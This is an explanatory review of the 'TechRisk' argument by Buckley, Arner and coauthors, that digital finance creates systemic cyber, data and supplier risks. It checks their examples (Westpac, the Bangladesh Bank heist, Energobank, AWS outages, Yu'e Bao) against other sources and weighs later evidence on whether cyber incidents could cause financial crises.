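# Douglas Arner and coauthors on the dark side of fintech and "TechRisk"

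## What is TechRisk, and where did the idea come from?

TechRisk is a name for the risks finance faces because it depends on digital technology: cyberattacks, the theft or misuse of data, and the failure of computer systems or of the companies that run them. Four researchers in financial law, Ross Buckley, Douglas Arner, Dirk Zetzsche and Eriks Selga, proposed the term in 2019 and 2020. They argued that bank regulation treated these risks as a minor part of "operational risk", and that they had become important enough to rank alongside the older risks of borrowers defaulting or market prices falling.

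Over about the past fifty years, banks and markets have digitised their records and transactions, and then begun to collect and analyse the resulting data. Buckley, Arner and colleagues (2020), in *TechRisk*, base their argument on this change and identify four parts of it: global markets in which institutions deal with one another; the burst of financial technology start-ups after 2008 (FinTech); the very fast digitisation of finance in developing countries, above all China; and the entry into finance of very large technology companies such as Amazon and Alibaba (BigTech). They call a BigTech firm that moves into finance a TechFin. It already has the customers and the data, and adds financial services afterwards.

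### The authors and the versions of the text

Buckley, the first-named author, is a law professor at the University of New South Wales in Sydney and at the time chaired a digital finance panel that advised Australia's securities regulator. Arner holds a chair in law at the University of Hong Kong and directed its Asian Institute of International Financial Law. Zetzsche holds a chair in financial law at the University of Luxembourg. Selga was a doctoral candidate in Hong Kong when the working paper came out and had become a research fellow at Arner's institute by the time of the journal article.

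Arner worked on the idea before the article. In 2019, Arner and three other editors published *Systemic Risk in the Financial Sector*, a book marking ten years since the 2008 crash, with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Arner wrote one of its chapters, the fourteen-page *Fintech, Regtech and Systemic Risk*, with two of the article's coauthors (Zetzsche, Arner and Buckley, 2019). In it they wrote of "global technology risk", and the later texts develop the chapter and its agenda for regulators.

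The catchier word came with the longer version. Buckley, Arner and colleagues (2019), in *The Dark Side of Digital Financial Transformation*, a working paper dated 5 November 2019, put "TechRisk" in the subtitle, and the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* published the revised text in 2020 (pages 35–62) under that one word. Most of the wording is the same. The authors added passages on COVID-19, which had sent much of the workforce home to work on systems of doubtful security; these passages bring urgency to the argument, though no figures. They also added a discussion of whether cloud companies are a kind of utility. (The working paper announces "five steps" for regulators and then lists seven, which the article puts right.)

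Two smaller edits are more telling because they widen the claim and soften it a little. In the working paper, the old rules fail to capture the risks "faced by financial institutions"; in the article, they fail to capture those faced by "the financial system". The article also changes technology risk from a new driver of "instability" to a driver of "potential instability".

Three of the four, Buckley, Arner and Zetzsche (2023), later carried the material into their book *FinTech*, which Cambridge University Press put online in November 2023. Chapters 17 and 18, *The New Systemic Risks* and *The New SIFIs* (systemically important financial institutions), return to cyber and data risk and to the dangers of very large new entrants. The word TechRisk appears in neither chapter title.

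The worry predated 2019. Buckley and colleagues cite a 2017 working paper from the International Monetary Fund on cyber risk and financial stability, and another from the same year by the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry association. The four lawyers mostly added a classification. They grouped cyberattacks, data problems and dependence on technology companies under one heading, and asked regulators to treat the group as a major risk in its own right.

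### How bank rules sorted risk

Regulators think about financial danger mainly in terms of systemic risk. Buckley and colleagues take their definition of it from a 2001 report by the Group of Ten, a forum of rich countries' finance ministries and central banks. Under this definition, an event must destroy economic value or confidence, damage a substantial part of the financial system, and be serious enough that it will quite probably hurt the real economy of jobs and production. Because loss of confidence is enough to meet the first condition, a crisis need not begin with bad loans. A cyberattack could in principle start one, though the other two conditions are much harder to meet.

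Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have broadly agreed that systemic risk has two main sources, size and connection. A firm is "too big to fail" if its collapse would endanger the system because of its scale alone. It is "too connected to fail" if many other firms rely on links with it that they cannot easily replace, and those firms are together critical to the system. A firm of this second kind may itself be quite small. In both cases, governments come under pressure to rescue the firm. Buckley and colleagues count not only payments and debts as links, but also shared business models, standard contracts and similar risk-management systems. This broad definition later lets them include a shared supplier of software or data.

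Before 2008, regulators focused mostly on individual banks, an approach called microprudential regulation. Macroprudential regulation, which addresses dangers arising from links between firms, became a priority only after the financial crisis. The main international standard was Basel II, an accord on how much capital banks must hold. For each kind of risk it covered, a bank had to hold some of its own funds, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb possible losses. This capital charge costs the bank money, so risks with high charges get management's attention.

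Buckley and colleagues describe five categories of risk in this system:

- credit risk, that a borrower or trading partner does not pay;
- market risk, that prices move against the bank;
- payment risk, that a payment fails to arrive or settle;
- operational risk, that processes, people or systems fail, or that some outside event causes a loss;
- legal risk, such as an unenforceable contract or a lawsuit.

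By their account, Basel II set capital charges for the first four risks and did little to address the fifth. The accord actually has three main charges, for credit, market and operational risk, and counts legal risk as part of operational risk. This difference does not affect their argument about technology, which Basel II treated as one of many possible causes of loss under operational risk. As a result, they argue, technology risk cost banks relatively little in capital and compliance, though they do not give a figure.

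### The central claim

Arner and coauthors argue that this treatment is "no longer sufficient nor appropriate" and that technology risk, including cyber and data risk, should be a separate form of risk. They reason that it can arise inside one institution or in the connections between institutions, and can directly damage confidence in the whole sector. A capital charge on each bank is poorly suited to risk that arises in those connections, because it makes the bank more resilient without changing the supplier that banks share.

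They also make a much stronger claim, that cybersecurity is now the most significant source of systemic risk. The two claims are easy to confuse but need different evidence. One could accept that regulation should treat technology as its own category of risk without believing that a hack is more likely than a property crash to cause the next crisis.

The article barely defines TechRisk, even though the term is in its title. The authors mostly write "tech risk" or "technology risks" and list what belongs to it. The closest thing to a definition came later, in a blog post that Buckley, Zetzsche and Arner wrote with another law professor, William Birdthistle, for a Duke University site. In *Digitalization of Finance, Covid19 and TechRisk* (2020), they describe TechRisk as the new risks that come from the "heavy and growing reliance of modern finance on technology", which is very broad. The article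 is also not quite consistent on its main point. Buckley and colleagues argue that technology risk goes beyond the operational category, but in their conclusion they refer to cybersecurity and tech risk "as categories of operational risk".

To organise the field they propose a framework in three parts.

1. *New sources of traditional risks.* Theft is as old as banking, but a thief who once robbed a single office can now attack the accounts of several firms in several countries at once.
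2. *New forms of risk.* When most large institutions run the same software, for instance, an attack that works on one may work on the others, and it is the sameness that creates the danger.
3. *Entirely new markets and systems.* In China, mobile payments through BigTech firms reached 16% of gross domestic product in 2017, on networks that did not depend on the traditional banks. The authors also put RegTech here, meaning technology for complying with financial rules or for supervising those who must comply.

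The list is useful as a checklist but works less well as a classification, since the authors place cybersecurity under both of the first two headings and organise the body of the article differently, covering cyber and data risks, then new kinds of institution, then new infrastructure. It probably works best as a reminder that digitisation does more than speed up old problems.

### Libra, a risk of every kind

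The article's first example is Libra, a digital currency that Facebook and a consortium of partners announced in 2019. Libra was to be a "stablecoin", a token whose value is tied to a pool of ordinary currencies. It would have run on a new payment system and a new digital identity scheme inside Facebook's applications, which had roughly three billion users. Buckley and colleagues ask five questions about the plan and link each to a type of risk.

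| What if... | Type of risk |
|---|---|
| hackers break into Libra and destroy it? | Cybersecurity |
| Facebook uses the data for its own purposes? | Data protection and privacy |
| somebody steals the users' data? | Data security |
| Facebook comes to dominate the international financial system? | A new systemically important institution |
| Libra becomes the dominant international form of money? | Technological infrastructure, and threats to competition |

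Libra is a good example because it raises every concern at once. Facebook would have brought size and connections on the first day, without the small beginning that gives regulators time to watch a start-up. But the five questions concern more than one kind of harm. Arner and his coauthors distinguish four aims of financial regulation: stability, integrity (keeping crime out), customer protection, and the efficient and inclusive working of the system. They say their subject is stability. The last two questions clearly concern stability, and so does the first if Libra had grown large enough. Facebook's use of personal data is primarily a matter of customer protection.

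None of these questions was tested in practice, because Libra never launched. The consortium renamed the currency Diem in December 2020, failed to win over American regulators, and sold its assets in early 2022. That makes Libra a slightly awkward example for authors who fear that TechFins will grow large before any regulator has the power to act, since regulators were aware of Libra before it could grow.

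### Westpac, a failure at one bank

The other illustration is a real case. In November 2019, about two weeks after the date on the working paper, AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that polices money laundering, took the bank Westpac to court. The article doesn't mention the case, but Buckley, Arner and colleagues called it "a potent contemporary example of TechRisk" that December in *The Dark Side of Digital Financial Transformation*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog. By their account, Westpac built its own alternative to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other international payment instructions, and "got the tech wrong". Some 23 million breaches of the laws against money laundering and terrorist financing followed, and the chief executive resigned. The later Duke University post adds that Westpac had wanted something cheaper and faster than SWIFT and had left out some of SWIFT's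 protections.

The figures are correct. AUSTRAC announced in 2020 that Westpac had admitted more than 23 million contraventions, including failing to properly report over 19.5 million transfer instructions worth more than A$11 billion. On 21 October 2020 the Federal Court ordered the bank to pay A$1.3 billion, then the highest civil penalty in Australian history, according to AUSTRAC's *Westpac ordered to pay $1.3 billion penalty*. The judge, Beach (2020), broke the contraventions down in *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Westpac Banking Corporation*: 19,502,841 reports that Westpac did not file on time, 3,516,238 transfers for which it failed to keep the required records, 76,144 reports without the payer's name, and some smaller groups.

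"Got the tech wrong" is a less reliable summary. Westpac certainly had channels outside SWIFT. In allegations quoted by the technology news site iTnews in *Westpac busted 23m times over epic money tracking system failure*, AUSTRAC said that foreign banks sent Westpac batches of instructions by other routes, and that these did not always include full details of who was paying whom. Beach found that Westpac's checks for missing reports were inadequate, particularly for these payments, and traced the lost records to old back-up systems and faulty configuration. Those are technology problems, but Beach also recounts that employees noticed in May 2017, and others again that August, that reports for one foreign bank were not reaching AUSTRAC. The news did not get to senior management, and the officer in charge of money-laundering reports learned of it only in May 2018. Westpac blamed "a mix of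 technology and human error" going back to 2009, as iTnews reported in *Westpac review asks if bank's IT stack is 'best practice'*, and this seems about right.

The most shocking part of the affair is that, according to the authors, paedophiles used Westpac's systems to pay for the abuse of children. Westpac admitted in court that it had failed to keep proper watch on 262 customers whose account activity matched known signs of such payments. Yet it had reported about 4,773 of these customers' international transfers on time, and Beach mentions only 37 late reports on customers with suspect transactions. The poor monitoring had even less to do with a faulty payment platform, because Westpac had most of the information and did not act on it as it should have.

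All this was a compliance failure at one bank. The harm Beach describes fell chiefly on law enforcement, which went without timely information for up to six years. The judge also mentions confidence in the financial system, but nothing in the case comes close to meeting the Group of Ten's test of damage to the real economy. In Arner and his coauthors' list of regulatory aims, the case falls under integrity, while their article is about stability. If Westpac counts as TechRisk, the term covers almost any serious failure in which a financial firm's technology played some part. A category that wide is fine, and operational risk is just as wide, but being an example of TechRisk, however costly, is not enough to make something an example of systemic risk. For that, Arner and his coauthors need to explain how trouble with one firm's computers would spread to everyone else.

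## How could a technology failure become a financial crisis?

Buckley and colleagues close their article by warning that tech risk "will translate into financial risk sooner or later". Explaining how is difficult, because bank computers fail fairly often and usually just inconvenience customers for a few hours. A failure becomes a crisis, in the Group of Ten's sense, only if it spreads beyond the firm where it began, either because many other firms share the fault or because they cannot operate without the firm that has it. Those firms must then lose so much money or confidence that the rest of the economy suffers. Buckley and colleagues look for such a path in cyberattacks, data, technology suppliers, TechFins and, very briefly, algorithms. They explain well why firms now depend on each other's technology, but they mostly assert that trouble at many firms would harm the wider economy.

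### Cyberattacks

Arner and coauthors argue that three developments have made hacking a threat to financial stability, not just a form of theft. First, finance adopts new technology quickly. Second, as firms move to the cloud, more data is held in fewer places, on less varied software. Third, each firm's security comes to depend on outsiders, such as its data centre or software supplier, and even on its employees' phones. An attacker who cannot break into a bank directly can try one of these instead.

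Countries also regulate cybersecurity differently. New York requires financial firms to appoint a chief information security officer and assess their risks periodically, while California has a looser requirement focused on consumer data. A 2016 European Union directive set common minimum standards, but Latvia divided the work among eight authorities while Estonia gave it to one. Arner and his coauthors argue that such gaps leave smaller firms exposed and slow cooperation between police forces, which lets an attack spread further. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

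The third development, mistrust, is probably the most original part of the argument. Countries and companies have emergency teams for cyber incidents, which informally warn each other about new weaknesses. If a government also gives its team police or intelligence work, the others may stop sharing what they know. Banks can create similar mistrust. In 2016 the heads of eight large American financial firms set up a centre that later ran a pilot project with the US government to share data on threats from foreign states. A regulator abroad might then wonder what the local branch of an American bank sends home. Mistrust explains why the response to an attack might fail, but not how the attack would do systemic damage. Arner and his coauthors also note that hostile states tend to have separate financial networks, which ought to limit how far an attack by one on the other could spread.

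Arner and his coauthors write that attackers could disrupt payment systems, corrupt the records of the institutions that hold securities for investors, or cripple other shared infrastructure. They call these "low-risk events", presumably meaning improbable ones, that could escalate if nobody contained them. They mention that finance is fragile because it runs on borrowed money and tends to amplify its own swings, but they do not trace how an attack would spread through the system. Corrupted records, for example, could cause a crisis because investors who cannot prove what they own cannot sell it or borrow against it. They would then miss payments due that day, and the firms expecting those payments would run short of cash too. How likely this is depends on how quickly the institution could restore its records from a clean copy, which the article does not discuss.

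Arner and his coauthors' statistics don't help much in explaining how a technology failure could become a financial crisis. They report that 15% more firms had a cyber event in 2018 than the year before, that the economic impact of cybercrime had grown fivefold in six years, and that insurance premiums had tripled in two. These figures measure how common and costly attacks are, and all of them could rise for years without a bank failing.

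### Two bank hacks

The article's two main examples are real, but the details differ somewhat from its account. In February 2016 criminals stole $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh. Arner and his coauthors write that they did so "by infecting a SWIFT server with malware", which sounds as if the criminals had broken into SWIFT's own network. The article's source is an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability*, in which Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017) put the malware on "the bank's SWIFT server". The difference matters because a breach of SWIFT's network would be a failure of shared infrastructure, not just of a single bank.

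According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the hackers entered the bank's network with deceptive emails and reached the terminals that connected it to SWIFT. From there they sent validly authenticated messages instructing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to move the money. Kopp and colleagues write that the hackers requested almost $1 billion and that a typing error stopped some of the requests. Fortune (2016) reported that most of the payments never went through and that SWIFT said the malware had not affected its network or core messaging.

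A loss of $81 million at one central bank is not a systemic event, but the method could be repeated, which is more worrying. Prosecutors allege that the same group got into several other banks in similar ways between 2015 and 2018 and tried to steal at least $1 billion. If this happened often enough, banks might stop trusting authenticated messages and start confirming large payments by hand, which would slow payments everywhere. Arner and his coauthors could have used the case to make this argument, but they use it only to illustrate that a network is as strong as its weakest link.

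Arner and coauthors' other example is a hacked Russian bank, whose trades they say totalled $400 million and moved the rouble by 15% against the dollar. They give no source for these figures, which Kopp and colleagues also use. The price movement is roughly right, but the trade total is wrong. The bank was Energobank, in Kazan. Hackers infected a computer on its trading system in September 2014, and on 27 February 2015 they placed orders worth more than $500 million. Only about $160 million of purchases and $90 million of sales went through, according to WeLiveSecurity (2016), the news site of ESET, a security firm that helped to investigate. For 14 minutes the rate swung between 55 and 66 roubles to the dollar. Group-IB, another firm that Energobank hired, calls this 20% in its *Analysis of Attacks Against Trading and Bank Card System*, which is correct when measured up from the bottom of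 the range. Measured down from the top, it is about 17%.

Energobank better supports Arner and his coauthors' argument, because the damage went beyond the bank. For fourteen minutes, everybody trading roubles for dollars faced a false price, but then the price recovered. The bank claimed a loss of only 244 million roubles, about $3.2 million, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2016), and there was no evidence that the hackers made any money. Russia's central bank doubted that there had been any manipulation, and said that traders' mistakes could have caused the swing. To start a crisis, a false price would have to last long enough to force other firms into something they could not undo, such as selling assets to cover losses calculated from it. The Energobank swing was too short for that and affected only one currency market.

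### Cyber-monoculture

The attacks described so far target one institution at a time. The sameness of large institutions' systems, which Arner and his coauthors call "cyber-monoculture", could make an attack systemic from the start.

A hypothetical example strengthens the case Arner and his coauthors make for looking beyond the single firm. Suppose that each of three big banks has a 1% chance of a crippling attack in a given year. If their systems have nothing in common, the chance that all three are crippled in the same year is one in a million. If they share one flaw, and whoever finds it can use it on all of them, the chance is close to one in a hundred. Each bank would still measure its own risk as 1%, so a regulator who examined them one by one would not notice the difference.

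It is odd, then, that Arner and coauthors give this only one paragraph, with no example or footnote. Kopp and colleagues had an example that comes closer than either of the bank hacks. In March 2013, attackers hit three South Korean banks with malware that erased files. It infected 48,000 computers, stopped work at some branches, disrupted transfers and cash machines, and caused losses estimated at $738 million. The attack did not become a financial crisis, but systems at several banks failed at the same time, as the theory requires.

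Arner and his coauthors also leave out the benefits of sharing a supplier. Firms often choose the same supplier because it is good, and a large cloud company can probably afford better security than a small bank. Sharing may therefore make attacks rarer but the successful ones much larger. Whether the system ends up safer depends on which effect is bigger, and the article has no estimate of either.

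### Data

Arner and his coauthors distinguish data security (keeping thieves out) from privacy, which is about who may collect personal data and for what purpose. They then name three risks.

The first is uncertainty about harm. Firms combine and reuse data in more and more ways, and regulators do not have a clear idea of what damage careless or dishonest use could do. Rules that let regulators audit algorithms help explain a loss afterwards but do little to prevent it.

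The second is the growing role of FinTech firms in lending and saving. Banks turn small deposits into large loans, while these newer firms rely on their own money, loans from groups of lenders and the sale of loans they have made. They may also judge borrowers by unconventional data of uneven quality. Large FinTech firms can suffer bad debts, cash shortages or runs by investors. Arner and his coauthors take this point from a 2018 speech by Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

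The third risk is that regulators will not be able to keep up. The data comes in huge volumes and in formats that differ from firm to firm, and it is often hard to tell where it came from or how good it is. Some of it is stored abroad, and countries' laws can conflict. A 2018 American law requires cloud companies to hand over data under a warrant even if they store it in another country, which European authorities say conflicts with their privacy law.

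Of these three, only the integration of FinTech firms leads to a crisis by a clear route. That route is familiar, since runs on banks and funds happened long before there were computers. The other two would make a crisis harder to see coming, which is serious, but something else would have to cause it.

### Suppliers that everyone shares

Many new FinTech firms run entirely on cloud services, and older banks increasingly use them too, first for backup and then to replace core systems that run on ageing mainframes. Arner and his coauthors argue that if a cloud supplier fails, its customers fail with it, however healthy their finances. As an example, they write that in 2017 Amazon's data centre in Hong Kong failed and took down the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, along with services such as Netflix.

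The outage happened in Northern Virginia. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes what went wrong on 28 February 2017. An employee was trying to fix a slow billing system and entered a command to remove a few servers. One part of the command was wrong, and it removed many more. Among them were servers for the index that recorded where every stored file in the region was. Amazon had to restart the index completely, which it had not done in its larger regions for many years, and full service took more than four hours to return. (Amazon's account does not name the customers it affected.)

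The outage is still a good example of dependence, perhaps a better one, with the location corrected. It just no longer has its most striking feature, a fault in Asia that cut off a regulator in Washington. Several other Amazon services stored their data in the failed system and broke down too. For two hours Amazon could not update the page that tells customers about outages, because the tool for updating it relied on the same system. If Amazon had not fully anticipated these dependencies, a bank renting space there was unlikely to have done so. The same region failed again in October 2025, according to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

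Aladdin, a different kind of shared supplier, is a software platform that investment firms use to run their back offices. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, built it. Buckley and colleagues write that about 25,000 investment professionals rely on Aladdin and that it helps manage roughly 7% of the world's financial assets, including those of some of BlackRock's biggest competitors. The 7% figure comes from a 2013 magazine article, so it was already old when they used it.

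A platform like Aladdin poses two separate dangers. It could stop working and leave a large share of the world's investors unable to manage their portfolios, or it could work perfectly but lead its users to the same view of risk, so that they all try to sell the same things at once. Arner and his coauthors present Aladdin mainly as an example of the first danger. They come near the second later, when they compare reliance on a few data providers with the similar business models that banks had before 2008, but they don't develop it. The second danger deserves more attention because it can arise without a malfunction or a hack, and falling prices are a well-known way for trouble at some firms to spread to all the others.

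Financial law usually lets a bank outsource its computing but expects it to supervise the supplier and stay responsible for the work. Arner and coauthors argue that no bank can police a company worth several times as much as itself, and add that Apple could buy Deutsche Bank with its pocket cash. But supervision depends less on market value than on having the right to inspect the supplier, the expertise to understand the findings, and a credible threat to leave. In a concentrated market, a bank mainly lacks the credible threat. Kopp and colleagues go further and call it "virtually impossible" to monitor the cyber weaknesses even of close business partners, whatever the contract says, and they do not limit this to large partners. Financial supervisors are no better placed, since technology suppliers usually fell outside their powers when Arner and coauthors wrote.

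### TechFins, between the bank and its customers

Arner and coauthors do not think that ordinary FinTech start-ups endanger the financial system, because these begin small and mostly want to sell to banks. They are more concerned about BigTech firms that move into finance. In *From FinTech to TechFin*, Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues (2017) had already described this change as a shift from financial intermediaries to data intermediaries, firms whose strength is what they learn about people through their main business.

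At first a TechFin may only pass its users on to licensed banks. It holds no deposits and makes no loans, so the usual thresholds for regulation, which depend on the size of a balance sheet, never apply. But it now stands between the bank and the bank's customers. The bank can replace a company that supplies data behind the scenes, but if it drops the TechFin, it loses the customers as well. Arner and coauthors therefore think that spreading the risk over several suppliers, which might work for cloud services, will not work here. Once a TechFin is the main route to an important bank's customers, they consider it as important as a new chief executive and want regulators to vet it accordingly. Later the TechFin may offer the financial service itself, and by then it may control a whole segment of the market.

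Arner and coauthors argue this mechanism more carefully than any other in the article, at least as far as dependence goes. It is much less clear what happens when the conduit breaks. Customers who lose an app keep their deposits and might just go to the bank directly. On the outcome, they say only that we will learn it when a service goes wrong, "with often surprising results".

They also worry about speed, because a firm can go from "too small to care" to "too large to ignore" and then to too big to fail before regulators understand what it is. Their example is Yu'e Bao, a money market fund run by Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba. Such a fund lends savers' money for short periods and lets them withdraw it at short notice. Yu'e Bao began in June 2013, became the fourth-largest fund of its kind in the world within ten months, and was the largest by April 2017. In November 2018 it managed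 nearly 2 trillion yuan, or a little under $290 billion, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2018).

Yu'e Bao grew very quickly, and its case shows each step by which technology could lead to a crisis. The technology that brought savers in quickly would let them leave just as fast. If enough of them withdrew at once, the fund would have to call in or sell what it had lent, and borrowers who relied on it would run short of money. But the case does not fully support the fear that regulators will act too late. Arner and his coauthors report that Chinese regulators imposed restrictions soon after the fund's first ten months, and that fears about Yu'e Bao and the payment service Alipay led Alibaba to move its financial business into a separate licensed company in 2014.

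The authors add that such concerns led China to classify Ant as a systemically important financial institution in late 2018. They cite no source for this, and it seems to be wrong. In November 2018, Ant was one of five companies in a trial of new rules for financial holding companies, as Reuters (2018) reported, but that is a different status. That month, unnamed sources also told Caixin Global that a planned list of more than 20 systemically important institutions would "possibly" include Ant.

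The rules for that list came out in the last weeks of 2018. The People's Bank of China's *Guiding Opinions of PBC, CBIRC and CSRC on Improving Regulation* (2018) set up an annual assessment. Institutions submit data by the end of June, and regulators draw up a preliminary list by the end of August. The document names no firm, and on that timetable no firm could have been classified before 2019. China does publish a list of systemically important banks, which had 21 names in February 2026 according to Xinhua's *China announces new list of systemically important banks* (2026), but because it covers only banks, it doesn't show whether Ant was classified.

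Still, Ant's reach made it a plausible candidate. Alipay had more than 700 million users a year in China, while each of the four biggest state banks had fewer than 600 million personal customers. Alipay and its rival Tenpay, which runs WeChat Pay, together handled over 90% of mobile payments made through non-bank firms. If both had stopped working, few shops could have managed for long.

### Algorithms

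Arner and coauthors discuss artificial intelligence in only a few sentences, in the passage on TechFins. They write that the algorithms are so complex that they are almost opaque, and that the behaviour of those that keep learning becomes "impossible to predict". They add that nobody has seen how pricing models built on machine learning perform over a full business cycle.

"Impossible" is too strong, since a lender can test a model on old data before using it and stop it from learning once it is in use. These steps may not be enough, because of the second point. A model trained only on data from good years has few examples of people losing their jobs, so it may rate borrowers as safe when they have merely been lucky. Testing it on old data from the same years will not reveal the mistake.

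If one lender's model misprices loans, that is the lender's own problem. The error would become systemic only if many lenders used similar models, or trained them on the same data, so that they all lent too freely to the same people and then all pulled back together. Arner and his coauthors mention cyber-monoculture, Aladdin and the similar business models of the years before 2008, but they do not connect them to make this argument. They list "model risk" as a driver of systemic risk in the heading of the article's last part, but do not discuss it there.

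## Is technology risk systemic, and does it need a category of its own?

Buckley and colleagues make their boldest claim on page 42 of the article, where they call cybersecurity "now the most significant source of systemic risk". On page 40 they call it "one of the major sources". To support the weaker claim, they need to show how a hack could plausibly cause a crisis. The stronger claim also requires a comparison with reckless lending, heavy borrowing and collapsing asset prices, the usual causes of bank failure, which they do not make.

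### The case against

The best argument against treating technology risk as systemic comes from Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016), whose *Cyber risk as systemic risk* predates the term TechRisk. They accept that hacks and breakdowns can badly hurt a single firm, but doubt that these could bring down a financial system. By their count, a systemic crisis hits a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, about once in 42 years. They distinguish the root cause of such a crisis from its trigger. The root cause, they argue, is that financial institutions have taken on too much risk, and the best warning sign is fast growth in credit. A computer failure does not cause reckless lending, so it cannot be a root cause. It could be a trigger, but a system that fragile has many possible triggers, and guarding against one of them would not help much.

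Danielsson and colleagues give the example of a country whose cash machines, or even whole payment system, stop working for a few days. In normal times this would be costly and annoying, but people would expect the service to come back. On 1 October 2008 it might have been disastrous, because people everywhere were turning bank balances into cash. The researchers think Britain and the eurozone were perhaps only hours from running out of cash.

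An attacker would therefore have to create such a moment, be very lucky, or keep access to the systems for years while waiting for one. Accidents and thefts happen at random times and to unrelated firms. Terrorists and activists could at best set off a crisis, and only if their timing were perfect. Only the largest states could do more, and even they would have to disable several systems and their backups at once. Danielsson and colleagues add that such a state might do as much harm by threatening world trade or seizing foreign assets.

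This explains well why so many hacks have passed without a crisis, but it is partly true by definition. If the root cause has to be excessive risk-taking, a cyberattack can never qualify, however much damage it does. Under the Group of Ten's definition, which Arner and his coauthors use, an event only has to destroy enough value or confidence to hurt the real economy. A long payments failure could do that even if no bank in the country had made a bad loan. Hilary Allen (2024), in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change*, notes that outages of just a few hours at M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, affected Kenya's economy.

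### Timing and trust

The argument about luck is also weaker than it looks. Warren, Kaivanto and Prince (2018), in *Could a cyber attack cause a systemic impact in the financial sector?*, an article in the Bank of England's quarterly bulletin, agree that hardly anyone except a state could shock the whole system. But an attacker, unlike a software fault, can wait until investors are nervous. Attacks are also cheaper than trade sanctions and easier to deny, and the tools can spread beyond the states that made them. The WannaCry attack of 2017 reportedly used tools that passed from American intelligence to Russian-linked criminals and then to North Korea. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, although financial firms largely escaped.

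Their Bulgarian example is more relevant. In June 2014, while the authorities were dealing with another troubled bank, false emails and social media posts suggested that FIB, the country's largest domestic bank, was short of cash. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The attack did not require breaking into any computer system, and a weak moment does not seem to have been very hard to find. Still, Warren and colleagues conclude only that there is a "credible case" for linking cyber risk to systemic risk. They knew of no cyber incident that had harmed the real economy through the financial system.

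The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors dangers to the financial system as a whole, went further in *Systemic cyber risk* (2020). It said that an incident becomes a crisis when it spreads from operations into finance and confidence, and the losses or disruption exceed what the system can absorb. The board worries most about the destruction, encryption or alteration of data that records who owns what. If customers believed that a bank could not recover their account balances, they might run on that bank and then on others, much as in any other panic.

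Damaged data is worse than an outage because a bank that restarts quickly may spread the errors. Warren and colleagues note that under international guidance, operators of payment and settlement systems should plan to resume within two hours, but finding out what an attacker has changed can take days or weeks. Backups may not help. When a fault at the bank BNY Mellon mispriced securities in 2015, it also corrupted the backup. Allen adds that an attacker who changes records slowly can wait until the bad data has replaced the good copies.

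This is a better account of how a crisis might start than anything in the TechRisk article, but it rests on scenarios. The ESRB (2020) acknowledged in its press release that it had worked "in the absence of historical precedents".

### One bank that cannot pay

Three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tried to quantify the danger. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, called their study a "pre-mortem", an examination of a disaster before it happens. They used records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, to simulate a day on which one of the five most active banks could receive payments but not send any. Money builds up at that bank, and the other banks run short. The economists counted a bank as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day fell far enough below their usual level.

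On average, 6% of the other institutions become impaired. These tend to be very large, so they hold about 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the share of the network at 31% in the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system*.

Several variations bear on the dispute about TechRisk:

- *A shared supplier.* If an attack hits all the clients of one service provider with several large and medium-sized banks on its books, banks with an average of 60% of assets become impaired.
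- *Timing.* An attack on the worst seasonal days does about 11% more damage than one on a typical day. Choosing the worst date for a particular large bank adds 38% compared with an attacker who knows nothing.
- *Small banks.* On 40% of days, there is some group of domestic banks, each with under $50 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions.
- *Duration.* The average shortfall across the system grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

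The result for suppliers is probably the best available evidence for Arner and his coauthors' view that regulators should look at shared technology and not just at each bank. The result for small banks supports their point that connections can matter more than size.

But "impaired" here means short of reserves, and a bank can be short of reserves without being close to failure. The missing payments are only delayed, and a central bank can lend against them. The study also estimates that if frightened banks hold back their own payments, the total that goes unpaid can exceed two and a half times daily GDP. Large payments add up to many times daily GDP even on an ordinary day, because banks send the same money back and forth, so the estimate is less alarming than it sounds. An attack might even slow a run, since a bank that cannot send payments cannot pay out to customers who want to withdraw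 their money.

The figures show that trouble would spread widely within a day. Whether it became a crisis would depend on how long it lasted, whether the bank could prove what it owed, and the state of the markets. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, point out that research has tended to treat cyber incidents and financial conditions as independent, the assumption that Warren and colleagues had questioned.

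### What has happened since 2020

The largest of several real tests since the article was an accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Some banks had service problems, and the London Stock Exchange's news service could not publish company announcements for part of the day. Trading and the main payment systems kept running. The outage was close to what Arner and his coauthors meant by cyber-monoculture, in which one flaw affects software that many firms run, but it did not threaten financial stability. An attacker who wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage with the same access.

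The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 was narrower and lasted about 14 hours. An automated system left the address record for a widely used database service blank, so other programs could not find the service. Amazon repaired the record in under three hours, but services that relied on the database took much longer to recover. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain, and of Venmo and Coinbase in the United States, had trouble reaching their accounts. They had little reason to think their money was gone, and this outage did not threaten stability either.

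Attacks on specialist suppliers have been smaller but have sometimes lasted longer. In March 2020 Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers to contain an apparent ransomware attack, and some customers could not make payments through it. In February 2023 an attack on ION Markets, which supplies software for trading derivatives, was still causing problems in that market about three weeks after it happened. That December about 60 American credit unions had outages after ransomware hit a supplier they shared.

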